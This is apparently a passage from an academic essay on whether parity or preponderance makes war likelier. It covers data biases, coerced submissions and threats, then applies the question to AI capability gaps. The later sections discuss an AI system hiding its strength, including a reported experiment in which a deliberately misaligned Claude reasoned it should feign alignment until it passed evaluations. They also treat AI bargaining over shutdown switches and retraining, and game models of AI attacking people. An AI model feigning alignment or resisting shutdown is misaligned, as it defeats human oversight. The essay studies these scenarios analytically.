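In the table at the start of the section, the risk of war is 0.24 for the mismatched pairs used in this example and zero for the matched ones. Suppose that 60 percent of equally powerful pairs divide the benefits equally, and that one side holds 90 percent of the benefits in the rest. Suppose also that in 90 percent of pairs with a nine-to-one power ratio, the stronger side holds 90 percent of the benefits, and that it holds only half in the rest. The average risk is then 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096 for equal pairs and 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 for unequal pairs. A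 researcher with no data on benefits would find that preponderance cuts the risk of war by three-quarters. If mismatches were instead four times as common among the unequal pairs, the same researcher would find that parity cuts it by three-quarters. Each result would be correct for its sample, and this may partly explain why half a century of tests has produced both answers.

Power and holdings probably match in most unequal pairs, because capabilities usually change slowly, though direct evidence on this is lacking. Such a match would make those pairs look peaceful in the data. A government that took those data as a reason to build up its power could be badly misled. If it starts equal to its neighbour in both power and benefits and then builds up to nine times its neighbour's strength, it moves to the bottom left cell of the table, where the stronger side has a reason to attack, and the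 risk rises from 0 to 0.24. It reaches the safe cell at the bottom right only once its neighbour has given up four-fifths of its share.

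## Conquests and submissions that the war data leave out

If a weak state is threatened and gives up most of what it holds, or disappears altogether, a study of interstate wars may have nothing to count. The same is true if an empire conquers a kingdom that COW doesn't list as a state. Most such cases involve very unequal sides, so leaving them out could make preponderance look more peaceful than it was. The size of the error depends on how many peaceful pairs the data also leave out.

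### Colonial wars in a separate list

COW keeps a separate list of extra-state wars, in which a member of the state system fights outside its borders against the forces of a non-member. *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees 2023) lists 163, compared with 95 interstate wars. A study that uses only the interstate list therefore omits about 63 percent of the wars on the two lists.

The list contains colonial wars and imperial wars. In a colonial war, the opponent is already a colony, dependency or protectorate. It usually wants independence, though some colonies fought over a single policy, as in the Hut Tax War. In an imperial war, the opponent is an independent polity that COW doesn't count as a member of the system, and the war is usually an attempt to colonize it. Imperial wars matter more for the debate about parity because they begin between separate polities, as interstate wars do.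 Colonial wars are closer to civil wars, so there is a better case for leaving them out.

The number of wars on the list also depends on whose deaths COW counts. The 1982 version listed only 51 wars. At that time, COW counted only the deaths of system members towards its threshold of 1,000, partly because states often made little attempt to record how many of their opponents died. An expedition that lost 50 men and killed 5,000 was therefore not a war, and the more one-sided the fighting, the less likely it was to qualify. COW now counts battle deaths on both sides. This change, new historical research and more recent wars together added 129 entries. COW also moved 14 of the original 51 to its list of civil wars because they took place inside the state's own borders.

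Some very one-sided violence fails COW's "effective resistance" test. The test requires either that both sides were organized for fighting from the start or that the weaker side killed at least 5 percent as many people as it lost. If an unprepared population lost 5,000 people and killed only 100 of its attackers, COW would not count the event as a war, because the threshold would be 250. A researcher studying what a very strong side does to a very weak one needs to consider such massacres too.

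The coding of who started these wars could also mislead. Sarkees explains that if local people suddenly attack an empire that is spreading across their region, COW records the local people as the initiators. A directed study that added the extra-state wars would then show some weak polities attacking far stronger ones, but not that the empire was already taking over their region.

### Why the conquered kingdoms were not states

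Many conquered kingdoms are missing because, for the years before 1920, COW counted a state as a member only if it had diplomatic missions from Britain and France. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) reprints the reasoning of Small and Singer, who wanted each member to be "a player more than a pawn". They used Britain and France as "legitimizers" because most other governments followed the lead of those two. They also thought governments rarely used recognition as a political weapon before the First World War, and withheld it only from polities that couldn't meet international obligations.

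This may have been true in Europe, but Britain and France were two of the main colonial powers in Africa and Asia. A kingdom that either of them hoped to conquer was unlikely to receive a permanent mission from both. The data therefore include kingdoms that the two empires accepted as diplomatic partners but omit many that they conquered, so the rule partly selects states by what later happened to them.

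In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) criticize COW's diplomatic requirement and what they call a size inconsistency, which disqualifies many mid-sized states before 1920. They argue that COW therefore misses entire systems of states. Their own criteria produced a list of 363 states, 100 of them completely new.

Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, list 482 states between 1816 and 2016. To be included, a state must have a population of at least 10,000, down from 100,000 in the first version. It must also have autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty must be uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

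The second version adds 120 states, all of which had ended by 1944. Fifty-six of them ended between 1880 and 1911, when colonial expansion was at its height. One of these was the Benin Empire, which the dataset lists as independent until a British expedition captured its capital in February 1897. Seventeen of the 120 were small German or Italian states, most of which joined larger neighbours, and some African kingdoms fell to other Africans rather than to colonial powers. The states that a stricter rule leaves out are clearly not a random sample, since so few of them survived.

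The ISD also records how states ended, with separate codes for colonization, conquest or annexation, voluntary unification, dissolution and partition. Another variable records whether anyone was killed in the process. Researchers can therefore distinguish a violent conquest from a takeover in which nobody died, which they can't do with a list of wars. These variables cover only 1816 to 1920, and mainly states that COW leaves out.

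Other researchers have revised the membership list. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal kept COW's population requirement but searched British and French archives for treaties, which added a number of polities and gave many others earlier entry dates. In *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, Gleditsch (2004) started from another revised list of states and found additional wars that qualified as interstate or civil. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) also includes groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. Under this broader definition, victory in conflict is not associated with longer survival, contrary to the usual view.

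### What the missing wars would do to the estimates

Adding the conquered polities to a dyadic study would add wars between very unequal opponents, but also many peaceful pairs, since most of these polities had no dealings with most states. The effect on the estimated risk of war depends on which pairs a researcher includes.

Suppose that equal pairs fight 2 wars per 10,000 dyad-years. Here are some invented figures for very unequal pairs:

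| Very unequal pairs in the sample | Dyad-years | Wars | Wars per 10,000 dyad-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized states only | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| With conquered polities, each paired only with empires active nearby | 150,000 | 30 | 2 |
| With conquered polities, each paired with every recognized state | 300,000 | 30 | 1 |

When only recognized states are counted, as in the first row, very unequal pairs have half the risk of equal ones. The difference disappears in the second row. It returns in the third, but only because that sample includes pairs such as Benin and Bolivia, which had little chance of fighting each other, as well as pairs such as Benin and Britain. The second row is therefore the better comparison.

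COW's rules also leave out wars between two non-members, which have their own category. Some of these were between fairly equal rivals, such as the Yoruba cities of Ibadan and Ijaye, whose war ended in 1862 when Ibadan destroyed Ijaye. Including these wars would raise the estimated risk at parity. The overall bias could therefore be in either direction, but a sample without most colonial conquests is unlikely to fairly represent what very strong states did in the nineteenth century.

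Nobody has settled the matter by rerunning the usual models with the missing kingdoms included, partly because CINC scores cover only members of the system. A researcher would have to estimate each missing kingdom's army, population and economy. The omissions are less of a problem for results from recent decades. Leaving out a conquest in 1897, for example, can't bias the coefficient for pairs of developing states from 1951 to 2000, though that sample also omits the wars that colonies fought for independence after 1950.

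### Independence lost without a war

Even a recognized state can lose its independence without appearing in the war data. Early on 15 March 1939, Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German troops would invade at six that morning. According to *15 Mar 1939* in the World War II Database, Hácha could agree to a peaceful occupation or face a destructive invasion. He gave in, and the Germans occupied Prague the same day. *The Occupation of Prague*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that Britain and France did not intervene, though they had taken responsibility for protecting Czechoslovakia.

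The occupation of the Czech lands and the Soviet takeover of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 both fall far short of COW's threshold for an interstate war. All three Baltic states let Soviet troops in after ultimatums. The German invasion of Denmark in April 1940 was part of a larger war that COW does count, but Denmark stopped fighting within hours and lost far fewer than the 100 men that would make it a participant. It could qualify only if a few hours of scattered resistance counted as committing 1,000 troops.

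After a takeover like this, the pair also drops out of the data. The Correlates of War Project keeps an overrun country in the system only if its government can maintain an independent force of at least 100,000 in active combat. Belgium and Serbia met this standard in the First World War, but the Dutch and Polish forces in exile did not in the Second. A government that surrenders at once has no such force in combat, so its country is removed from the system.

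Albania's membership in the COW state system, for example, ends on 7 April 1939, the day Italy invaded. COW's yearly files include any state that was a member at some point in the year, so Italy and Albania form a pair in 1939 but not in 1940. The fighting was too brief and too small to count as a war, so in a study of wars the pair is coded as at peace in 1939, the year of the invasion.

Suppose a strong state has ten weak neighbours. In the first year it takes over five of them without a war, and it leaves the other five alone for the next 49 years. The data then contain 10 + 5 × 49 = 255 dyad-years and no wars, so the strong state looks peaceful. If researchers also counted the loss of independence as an outcome, they would record five events, or about one per 51 dyad-years. That is more than a hundred times the rate at which wars begin across all pairs of states.

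COW's exclusion of states controlled by another country works in the opposite direction. More than 25 governments recognized Slovakia after it separated from the Czech lands, but COW leaves it out because it had signed over its foreign policy to Germany. COW leaves out Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in China, for a similar reason. If included, each would have formed a very unequal and apparently peaceful pair with the country that controlled it.

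Studies of disputes should miss fewer of these cases, because threatening to invade a member state meets the definition of a militarized dispute. But the end of Czech independence would count as one of some 2,500 disputes, weighted the same as a border incident in which nobody lost anything.

*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death, the term researchers use for the disappearance of a state, as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable to being coerced out of existence. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, reports that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, and finds that state death has become rare since 1945.

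The number of states that died without a war is harder to establish. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous student notes on Fazal's article, reports 50 deaths among 202 states from 1816 to 2003, most of them violent. These figures are only a rough guide because the notes are a weak source. They imply that a minority of the states died without violence, and therefore without a war. The number that died without a war could be considerably higher, because a violent takeover can easily kill fewer than 1,000 soldiers and so not count as a war.

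### Threats that worked and threats that failed

In most coerced concessions, a state gives up much less than its independence. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another change something, such as who held a territory or what policy it followed, and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of these cases, or 41 percent.

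Stronger challengers did worse:

| Challenger's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 59 (36.2 percent) |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 28 (59.6 percent) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 (18.2 percent) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8 percent) |

The table compares simple percentages and doesn't adjust for other differences between the cases. "Spent more" includes challengers that spent only slightly more, so the first row isn't a success rate for overwhelmingly strong states. The nuclear row comes closer to measuring that rate, but it has only 33 cases. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that threats backed by nuclear weapons succeeded 30 percent of the time, which is higher but still low.

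A strong state can still get some or all of what it wanted after its threat fails. Sechser counts a threat as a failure if the target complied only in part, or if the challenger then took what it wanted by force. For example, Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove it out. Sechser records the results of force separately, so researchers can tell a strong state that gave up from one that carried out its threat.

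Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes the low success rate to targets' concern for their reputation, since a state that gives in may look like an easy target for further demands. A challenger can offset this risk by demanding less or offering something in return, but strong challengers are more likely to underestimate it and offer too little. His example is the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues instead that targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply.

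The success rate probably also reflects which demands states make. If stronger states ask for more, as bargaining models predict, their threats can fail more often even though their strength makes any given demand easier to enforce. Sechser's rules exclude implicit demands, so a weak state that gives way before anyone threatens it isn't in the data. He also leaves out cases where a state seizes something first and then dares the other to take it back. The share of weak states that give in to strong ones could therefore be much higher than 36 percent.

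The main problem for studies of war is that a strong state's successful and failed demands can look the same in the data. A researcher records a peaceful year both when a weak state hands over a province and when it refuses and the strong state backs down.

Dispute data don't fully solve this problem. Sechser points out that they may miss the most successful threats, which the target obeys before either side takes any military action. He could match only 124 of the 1,881 disputes between 1918 and 2001 to threats in his own data. If each of those disputes matches a different threat, 86 of his 210 threats, or about 41 percent, don't appear in the dispute data. The figure is approximate because several threats can belong to one dispute and the older disputes have no written summaries to check against.

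### Peace and what the weaker side loses

Sechser's data for 1939 include Soviet threats against four much weaker neighbours: Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Finland refused and fought, losing about a tenth of its territory but remaining independent. The other three accepted Soviet bases and lost their independence within a year. In a study of wars, Finland counts as a failure of preponderance to keep the peace, and the three Baltic states count as successes.

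This shows that whether two states went to war can be a poor guide to how the weaker one fared. It doesn't follow that weak states should always fight. Some 25,000 Finnish soldiers died, and Poland fought in the same year and still lost its independence.

Preponderance writers can reply that most weak states today live next to stronger ones without being annexed. Fazal's finding that states now rarely disappear supports them, because it means that bloodless annexations can't explain most of the recent peace between unequal states. That peace could still depend on smaller concessions, such as a military base or a change in foreign policy. Strong states often obtain these without an explicit threat, and no dataset of wars or disputes records them.

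In the bargaining model where the strong side demands everything, the risk of war falls towards zero because the weak side keeps nothing. A low rate of war among very unequal pairs could mean that strong states leave weak ones alone, or that weak states have already given strong ones what they want. Suppose one region has 100 weak states, of which 2 fight a war against a stronger neighbour over a century and 20 submit and lose their independence. In another region with 100 weak states, 6 fight and 2 lose their independence. Judged by its rate of war, the first region looks three times as safe, although ten times as many of its weak states lose their independence.

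## What the findings can say about a very large AI capability gap

A large lead in AI could give one side a much greater advantage than the stronger state had in most pairs in the historical data. In the pairs Gibler studied, the stronger state held about 86% of the combined capabilities on average, a ratio of roughly six to one. Any estimate for an advantage of a million to one has to extrapolate far beyond the typical case, and it depends mostly on the formula used to extrapolate.

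### Extending the historical pattern

Suppose a study finds that the log-odds of war are lower by 1 at ten to one than at equality. The odds at ten to one are then about 37 percent of the odds at equality. Four formulas that all fit this result give very different odds for larger advantages:

| Formula | Odds at 10:1 (equality = 1) | Odds at 1,000:1 | Odds at 1,000,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the stronger side's share | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
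| Single drop at ten to one | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of the ratio | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Curve in the logarithm, lowest at 100:1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 55 |

The share hardly rises beyond ten to one, so with that measure even a ratio of a million to one lowers the odds of war only slightly further. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the ratio multiplies the odds by 0.37, so at a million to one they are about a four-hundredth of their value at equality. The curve in the last row is −(4/3)*L* + (1/3)*L*², where *L* is the number of tenfold steps. With that curve, the odds of war are 55 times as high at a million to one as at equality.

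Published estimates have the same problem. Gibler's basic model uses the share, and its coefficient of −0.304 implies that the odds of a dispute at a capability ratio of a million to one are 86 percent of the odds at equality. The coefficient of −0.16 on the logarithm of the ratio, estimated from pairs of developing states, implies 11 percent. The samples differ, but at ten to one the two estimates are much closer, at 88 and 69 percent.

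The historical data can't settle which formula is right at such ratios. Most pairs with very large ratios are a great power and a distant microstate, and their ratios are also the least reliable. Gibler finds that COW records no iron and steel production in 56 percent of state-years and no urban population in 21 percent, so a very small state's score may be based on only three or four tiny figures. If its true score is 0.00001 and COW records 0.00002, a state with a score of 0.1 will appear to be 5,000 times as strong when it is really 10,000 times as strong.

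The four formulas also leave out how the gap arose, although Hegre found that one state's growth can raise the risk of conflict. In a pure gravity model, a coefficient of −1 on each tenfold step in the ratio means that a state's own tenfold growth raises the log-odds by 1. If one state's power grew a millionfold, the odds of war would rise about 400-fold, and the risk would go from one war in 6,800 dyad-years to between 5 and 6 percent a year. Nobody should take this estimate literally, but an AI lead would come from one side's growth, so the estimate is at least as reasonable as the reassuring one in the third row.

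### From AI scores to military power

It is also unclear what capability ratio an AI lead would produce. Researchers measure AI systems by their scores on benchmark tests, or by how long a person would need for the tasks the systems can complete. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly into a percentage chance of winning a conflict.

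Even the ratio between two AI systems depends on the choice of scale. Suppose one system answers 98 percent of a test's questions correctly and another answers 90 percent. The better system's score is 1.09 times as high, but the weaker one makes five times as many mistakes. If the better system can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the weaker one can complete tasks that take 4 hours, the ratio is four to one. If that length doubles every six months for both, the weaker system is one year behind. These figures are all correct, but none can replace the capability ratio in a model of war.

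CINC scores would barely reflect a lead in AI. Suppose the invented state of Belmar develops the world's best AI while Arden, with its larger population and steel industry, has none. CINC would still put Arden ahead by about 12.5 to one, before counting any rise in Belmar's energy use and military spending. A coefficient estimated with CINC scores describes the effect of having more people and factories, and there is no particular reason to expect better software to have the same effect.

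To win a war by using a better AI system, a state needs enough chips and electricity to run many copies. Its armed forces have to use them well, in planning, weapons or cyberattacks, and the rival must fail to copy the system or find a defence. A large lead in AI capability could therefore bring little military advantage, while a small one could be decisive if it let one side disable the other's communications on the first day.

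A simple formula covers both possibilities. If one side has *r* times the other's capability, let its chance of winning be:

*r*ᵐ / (*r*ᵐ + 1)

Here *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. With a lead of two to one, the stronger side's chance of winning is 53 percent if *m* is 0.2, 67 percent if *m* is 1 and 97 percent if *m* is 5. No one has established a value of *m* for AI, and it could differ between a cyberattack and the occupation of a country. Without a value for *m*, we can infer very little about a state's chance of victory from a claim that it is "ten times ahead" in AI.

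### A lead that is still growing

The danger of war could begin before either state has much of an advantage. If both expect one to pull far ahead, the other may prefer to fight now. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's model of preventive war.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts from AI. First, researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a system's accuracy and the data and computing power used to train it, so companies have a reason to keep investing in both. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew. Third, AI systems may help build better ones, which could speed up progress. Goldstein applies these reasons to a conflict between AI and people, but they matter equally for two states developing AI at different rates.

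A sudden jump in performance can result from steady improvement. If a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 90 percent of the time. A rival that watched only completed tasks would see a weak system suddenly become reliable. If the task were a cyberattack that fails when any step fails, military power would change suddenly too.

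Goldstein notes that Fearon argued in a 1996 paper that rational states may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. Discontinuous shifts are harder to handle. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's list of sudden shifts that made war more likely, which includes Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. Levy also argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to build up its own forces, find allies or reach an accommodation.

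Fearon's model can be used to calculate the size of the incentive. Suppose two states are equal today, but A expects AI to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent in the next period. As in the earlier example, holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 to each side, holding it for one period is worth 1, and a war costs B the equivalent of 2. If B fights now, it expects 5 − 2 = 3. If it waits, A can give it at most 1 in this period. After that, B would expect 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 from a war, so A could give it nothing. B therefore attacks, and would do so unless war cost it more than 4.

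A researcher would record this war at parity and count it as evidence that equality is dangerous. But B would have fought because it expected to become hopelessly inferior. If wars of this kind are common, the finding that equal pairs fight more is no reason to think that the arrival of an overwhelming advantage would be safe.

A follower that expects to catch up quickly may have less reason to attack. Goldstein cites Levy's view that the preventive motive is weaker when the rising state has limited room to grow. But a temporary lead gives the leader a reason to attack. If A has reached 95 percent and expects to fall back to 50, and war also reduces its payoff by 2, fighting now is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This fits Schub's finding that states with a large advantage are more likely to attack if they expect to lose it.

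All this assumes that both governments can see the shift coming. If A's progress is secret, B has no reason to attack before the shift happens. But secrecy could also lead B to attack because of a breakthrough that A hasn't made.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project has less drastic options than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening to sabotage such projects, for example with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. A state has little reason to begin a project that would give it dominance if it expects its rivals to disable the project.

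They deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. In their view, states already have the means and motive to threaten destabilizing projects, and the task is to turn that into a stable system that deters such projects and prevents escalation. They contrast this with earlier calls for one side to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

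A state might sabotage a rival's AI project for a reason similar to Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The raid destroyed one facility and didn't start a war between the two countries, so a study of wars wouldn't count it. Sabotage of AI projects could likewise become common without changing the rate of war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence of this kind as promising, partly because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. The paper finds deterrence most worth considering when there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and governments still have little ability to limit these risks. But it also says that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently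 and could lead to military escalation.

It also says that the system could break down if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, because the threat would then depend on ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. In the preventive-war example, suppose that B has time for one attempt at sabotage, which reduces its payoff by 0.5. If the attempt works, the two states stay equal and B keeps half the prize, worth 5. If it fails, B gets at most 1, as it would from waiting. With an 80 percent chance of success, sabotage is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = 3.7, which is better than the 3 that B expects from war. Below a 62.5 percent chance of success, war is better. A could therefore make a full-scale attack more likely by protecting its data centres better.

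Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a project, so a government might have to repeat it. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of starting a war, ten attempts have about a 40 percent chance of starting at least one. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because a missile launch is easy to recognize and a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary commercial one. If 2 percent of large projects were dangerous, and intelligence agencies flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones, only about 27 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, and a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones.

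### When an AI system faces people

The gap could also open between an AI system and people in general. Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that war between them is fairly likely if their goals conflict, but he limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. He thinks the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, so strategic models no longer apply to much stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

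*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) similarly sorts AI systems into those that people can reliably control (low power), those that could reliably overpower humanity (high power) and those in between (moderate power). It analyzes the wide middle range, so the best-developed work on conflict between AI and people deliberately leaves out the very large capability gap.

Goldstein's version of the bargaining model helps to explain why. In it, war destroys a fraction *d* of the disputed resources. If A would win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to share. They have 20 percent of the resources to bargain over if war would destroy 20 percent, but only 0.1 percent if A could win so quickly that war would destroy no more than that.

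When war would destroy very little, even a small disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 55 percent and B puts its own at 50 percent. They can still find a division of the resources that both prefer to fighting if war would destroy 20 percent of them, but not if it would destroy only 0.1 percent.

Even when one side is almost certain to win, a peaceful deal still exists if the two sides agree about the odds, but it is worth very little to the weaker side. An AI system with a 99.9 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 0.1 percent of the resources would refuse any deal that gave it less than 99.8 percent, so people would keep at most 0.2 percent. If they accepted, the outcome would count as peace in a study of wars, as it did for the states that submitted without fighting.

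An AI system that started under human control and ended far stronger than people would also have to pass through the middle range. If the risk of war there were 2 percent a year, a ten-year passage would carry an 18 percent risk and a one-year passage a 2 percent risk. But the much faster shift in power in a one-year passage would give people a stronger reason to attack first, and the AI system a reason to act before they do. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

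Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and a switch that lets people turn them off. If people allow even limited self-improvement, the AI system becomes stronger and can ask for more. If the system accepts the switch, it becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use the switch later. States have the same difficulty when they bargain over a strategic hill or river crossing, but they can usually find something else to trade.

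### Which assumptions carry over from states

The studies of states assume that each side can roughly judge the other's strength. Governments count soldiers and ships, and they often know how earlier wars over the same land turned out. Goldstein lists many reasons why judging strength would be harder with AI. There has never been a war between AI and people, AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and researchers have limited insight into how the systems reach decisions. He also expects people to be overconfident, since many find it hard to imagine AI as anything but an obedient servant. If people were certain they would win and an AI system put its own chance at 90 percent, war would have to destroy about 47 percent of the disputed resources for any deal to be possible.

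Disagreement about strength could therefore be dangerous even when one side is far stronger, if the weaker side doesn't realize that it is weaker.

An AI system might also hide its strength. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, meaning one with goals its makers didn't want. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. But people can examine an AI system in ways that no government can examine a rival. They can run copies of it, put them in thousands of invented situations and study their internal workings. Goldstein recommends more investment in this kind of research. Whether an AI system's strength is more or less visible than a state's may depend on how much progress that research makes.

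The findings about territory are hard to apply to AI. States that share a border are much more likely to clash, but an AI system has no border and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so it could be counted as a neighbour of everyone or of no one. *Power, Parity, and Place* emphasizes that a state's strength declines with distance, and Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI. People could not count on distance to protect them from an AI system that worked through computer networks.

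Territory also helps states to keep wars limited. Goldstein borrows the idea of focal points from the economist Thomas Schelling. These are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, that each side expects the other to respect. He gives the following example, with the payoff to the side choosing the row listed first:

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
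|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is worthwhile for each side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Focal points can provide that confidence. They usually depend on symmetry, since each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to spare in return, and may be immune to biological weapons. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, to create some symmetry. That might provide a clear boundary, but it would also give them a secure base for growing stronger.

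The costs of war are also harder to estimate. Losing a data centre might matter little to an AI system with copies elsewhere, while a change to its goals might be as bad for it as destruction, even if none of its hardware were damaged. People would have to guess at these costs, and bargaining models suggest that uncertainty about an opponent's costs is a common cause of war.

An AI system's cost of fighting would also depend on how much it needed people. As long as people run the power stations and make the chips, a war against them could destroy the system too. That protection would weaken if machines took over the work. In the earlier example where A makes a demand without knowing B's cost of fighting, the risk of war rises as A's cost falls, at least until A demands everything. If an AI system became stronger and less dependent on people at the same time, its cost of fighting would give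 it less and less reason for restraint. Two unequal states rarely change in both ways quickly.

Most states also survive defeat, as Finland did in 1940. Salib and Goldstein expect a conflict between people and AI to be much closer to all or nothing, because an attacker that didn't permanently disempower the other side would risk a counterattack. Each side might then fight even at very poor odds, since surrender would be no safer than defeat. Estimates from wars whose losers mostly survived are therefore a weak guide to such a conflict.

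COW's definitions would exclude a conflict with an AI system from the data, because an AI system isn't a member of the state system. Even between two states, an attack that killed a million civilians before any army could respond would not count as a war. Goldstein suggests that civil war may be the closer comparison, with AI systems and people living in the same country under unequal laws. If so, studies of ethnic groups' military and political power are more relevant than most studies of states.

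### Great power without recognised holdings

An AI system is legally the property of whoever created it. Salib and Goldstein point out that it has no rights or duties and can't own anything, while its owner may change or delete it and can call on the police and courts for help. If such a system became powerful, the mismatch between its power and its holdings would be extreme, because it might have a high chance of winning a conflict while having no recognised share of anything.

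Models of a mismatch between power and holdings differ on how likely it is to lead to war. For a side with a 90 percent chance of winning and no holdings, Powell's formula gives a 25 percent probability of war, because the other side can make concessions. The one-period model of Herrera and colleagues gives 90 percent, because the peacetime division can't change. Both figures depend on assumptions about the cost of war, so the difference between them matters more than their exact size. Current law is closer to the model without concessions, since people have no legal way to give an AI system anything it can keep.

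Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which people and AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting the system down or retraining it to have different goals, so "attack" covers things AI companies do routinely.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

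Each side gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and only 1,000 if both attack. But each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to attack.

The conclusion depends on payoffs that Salib and Goldstein considered reasonable but did not estimate. They assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders and that seizing resources is worth the damage. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides, so each would rather give way if it expects the other to attack.

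The game is also symmetrical, which suits the study of moderate power but not of a very large gap. If an AI system could defeat people easily, it might get nearly 5,000 from attacking whether or not they fought back. People might get nothing from fighting, so their choice would hardly matter. Peace would then depend entirely on whether the AI system had some reason to prefer it.

### Whether trade and law would favour compromise

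Salib and Goldstein think trade could give both sides a reason to keep the peace. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might then give an AI system computing power to use for its own goals in return for the cure for a disease. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it, but billions of small exchanges could make peace more valuable to both sides than victory.

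They don't expect other legal protections to work as well. Threatening AI systems with punishment has little effect if they already expect to be shut down. A bare right not to be shut down is hard to trust, because it helps the AI system only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it. Trade, by contrast, makes both sides better off, so both have a reason to continue it.

The effect on their game is easy to see. Suppose trade adds an amount *T* to what each side gets from peace. Peace becomes an equilibrium once 3,000 + *T* is more than 5,000, so *T* must be above 2,000. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because nobody wants to be the only one not attacking. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will be peaceful. The probability has to be above:

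1,000 / (*T* − 1,000)

If *T* is 3,000, each side must think peace at least as likely as attack, but if *T* is 11,000, a 10 percent chance of peace is enough. Large gains from trade therefore make peace much less fragile, even when the two sides don't trust each other.

Russett and Oneal found that trade also goes with fewer disputes between states. Goldstein cites the idea that states avoid war to protect their commerce. But these results mostly concern states that need each other to some degree. European powers traded with Benin for centuries before Britain conquered it.

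An AI system much more capable than people could still gain from trading with them because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can do 1,000 units of research or 100 repairs, and a person can do 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The AI system gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI system trades the person 5 units of research for each repair, both gain, even though the AI system is far better at both jobs.

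This guarantees that trade can be worth something, but not that it is worth more than conquest. People use land, energy and materials that an AI system could use for its own purposes. In the game, an AI system that gained 500 from trade and 2,000 from taking people's resources would still attack. The gap in ability matters because the more an AI system could produce with those resources, the more it would gain by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would do little good if people's comparative advantage ran out, though they expect it to last longer than many people think.

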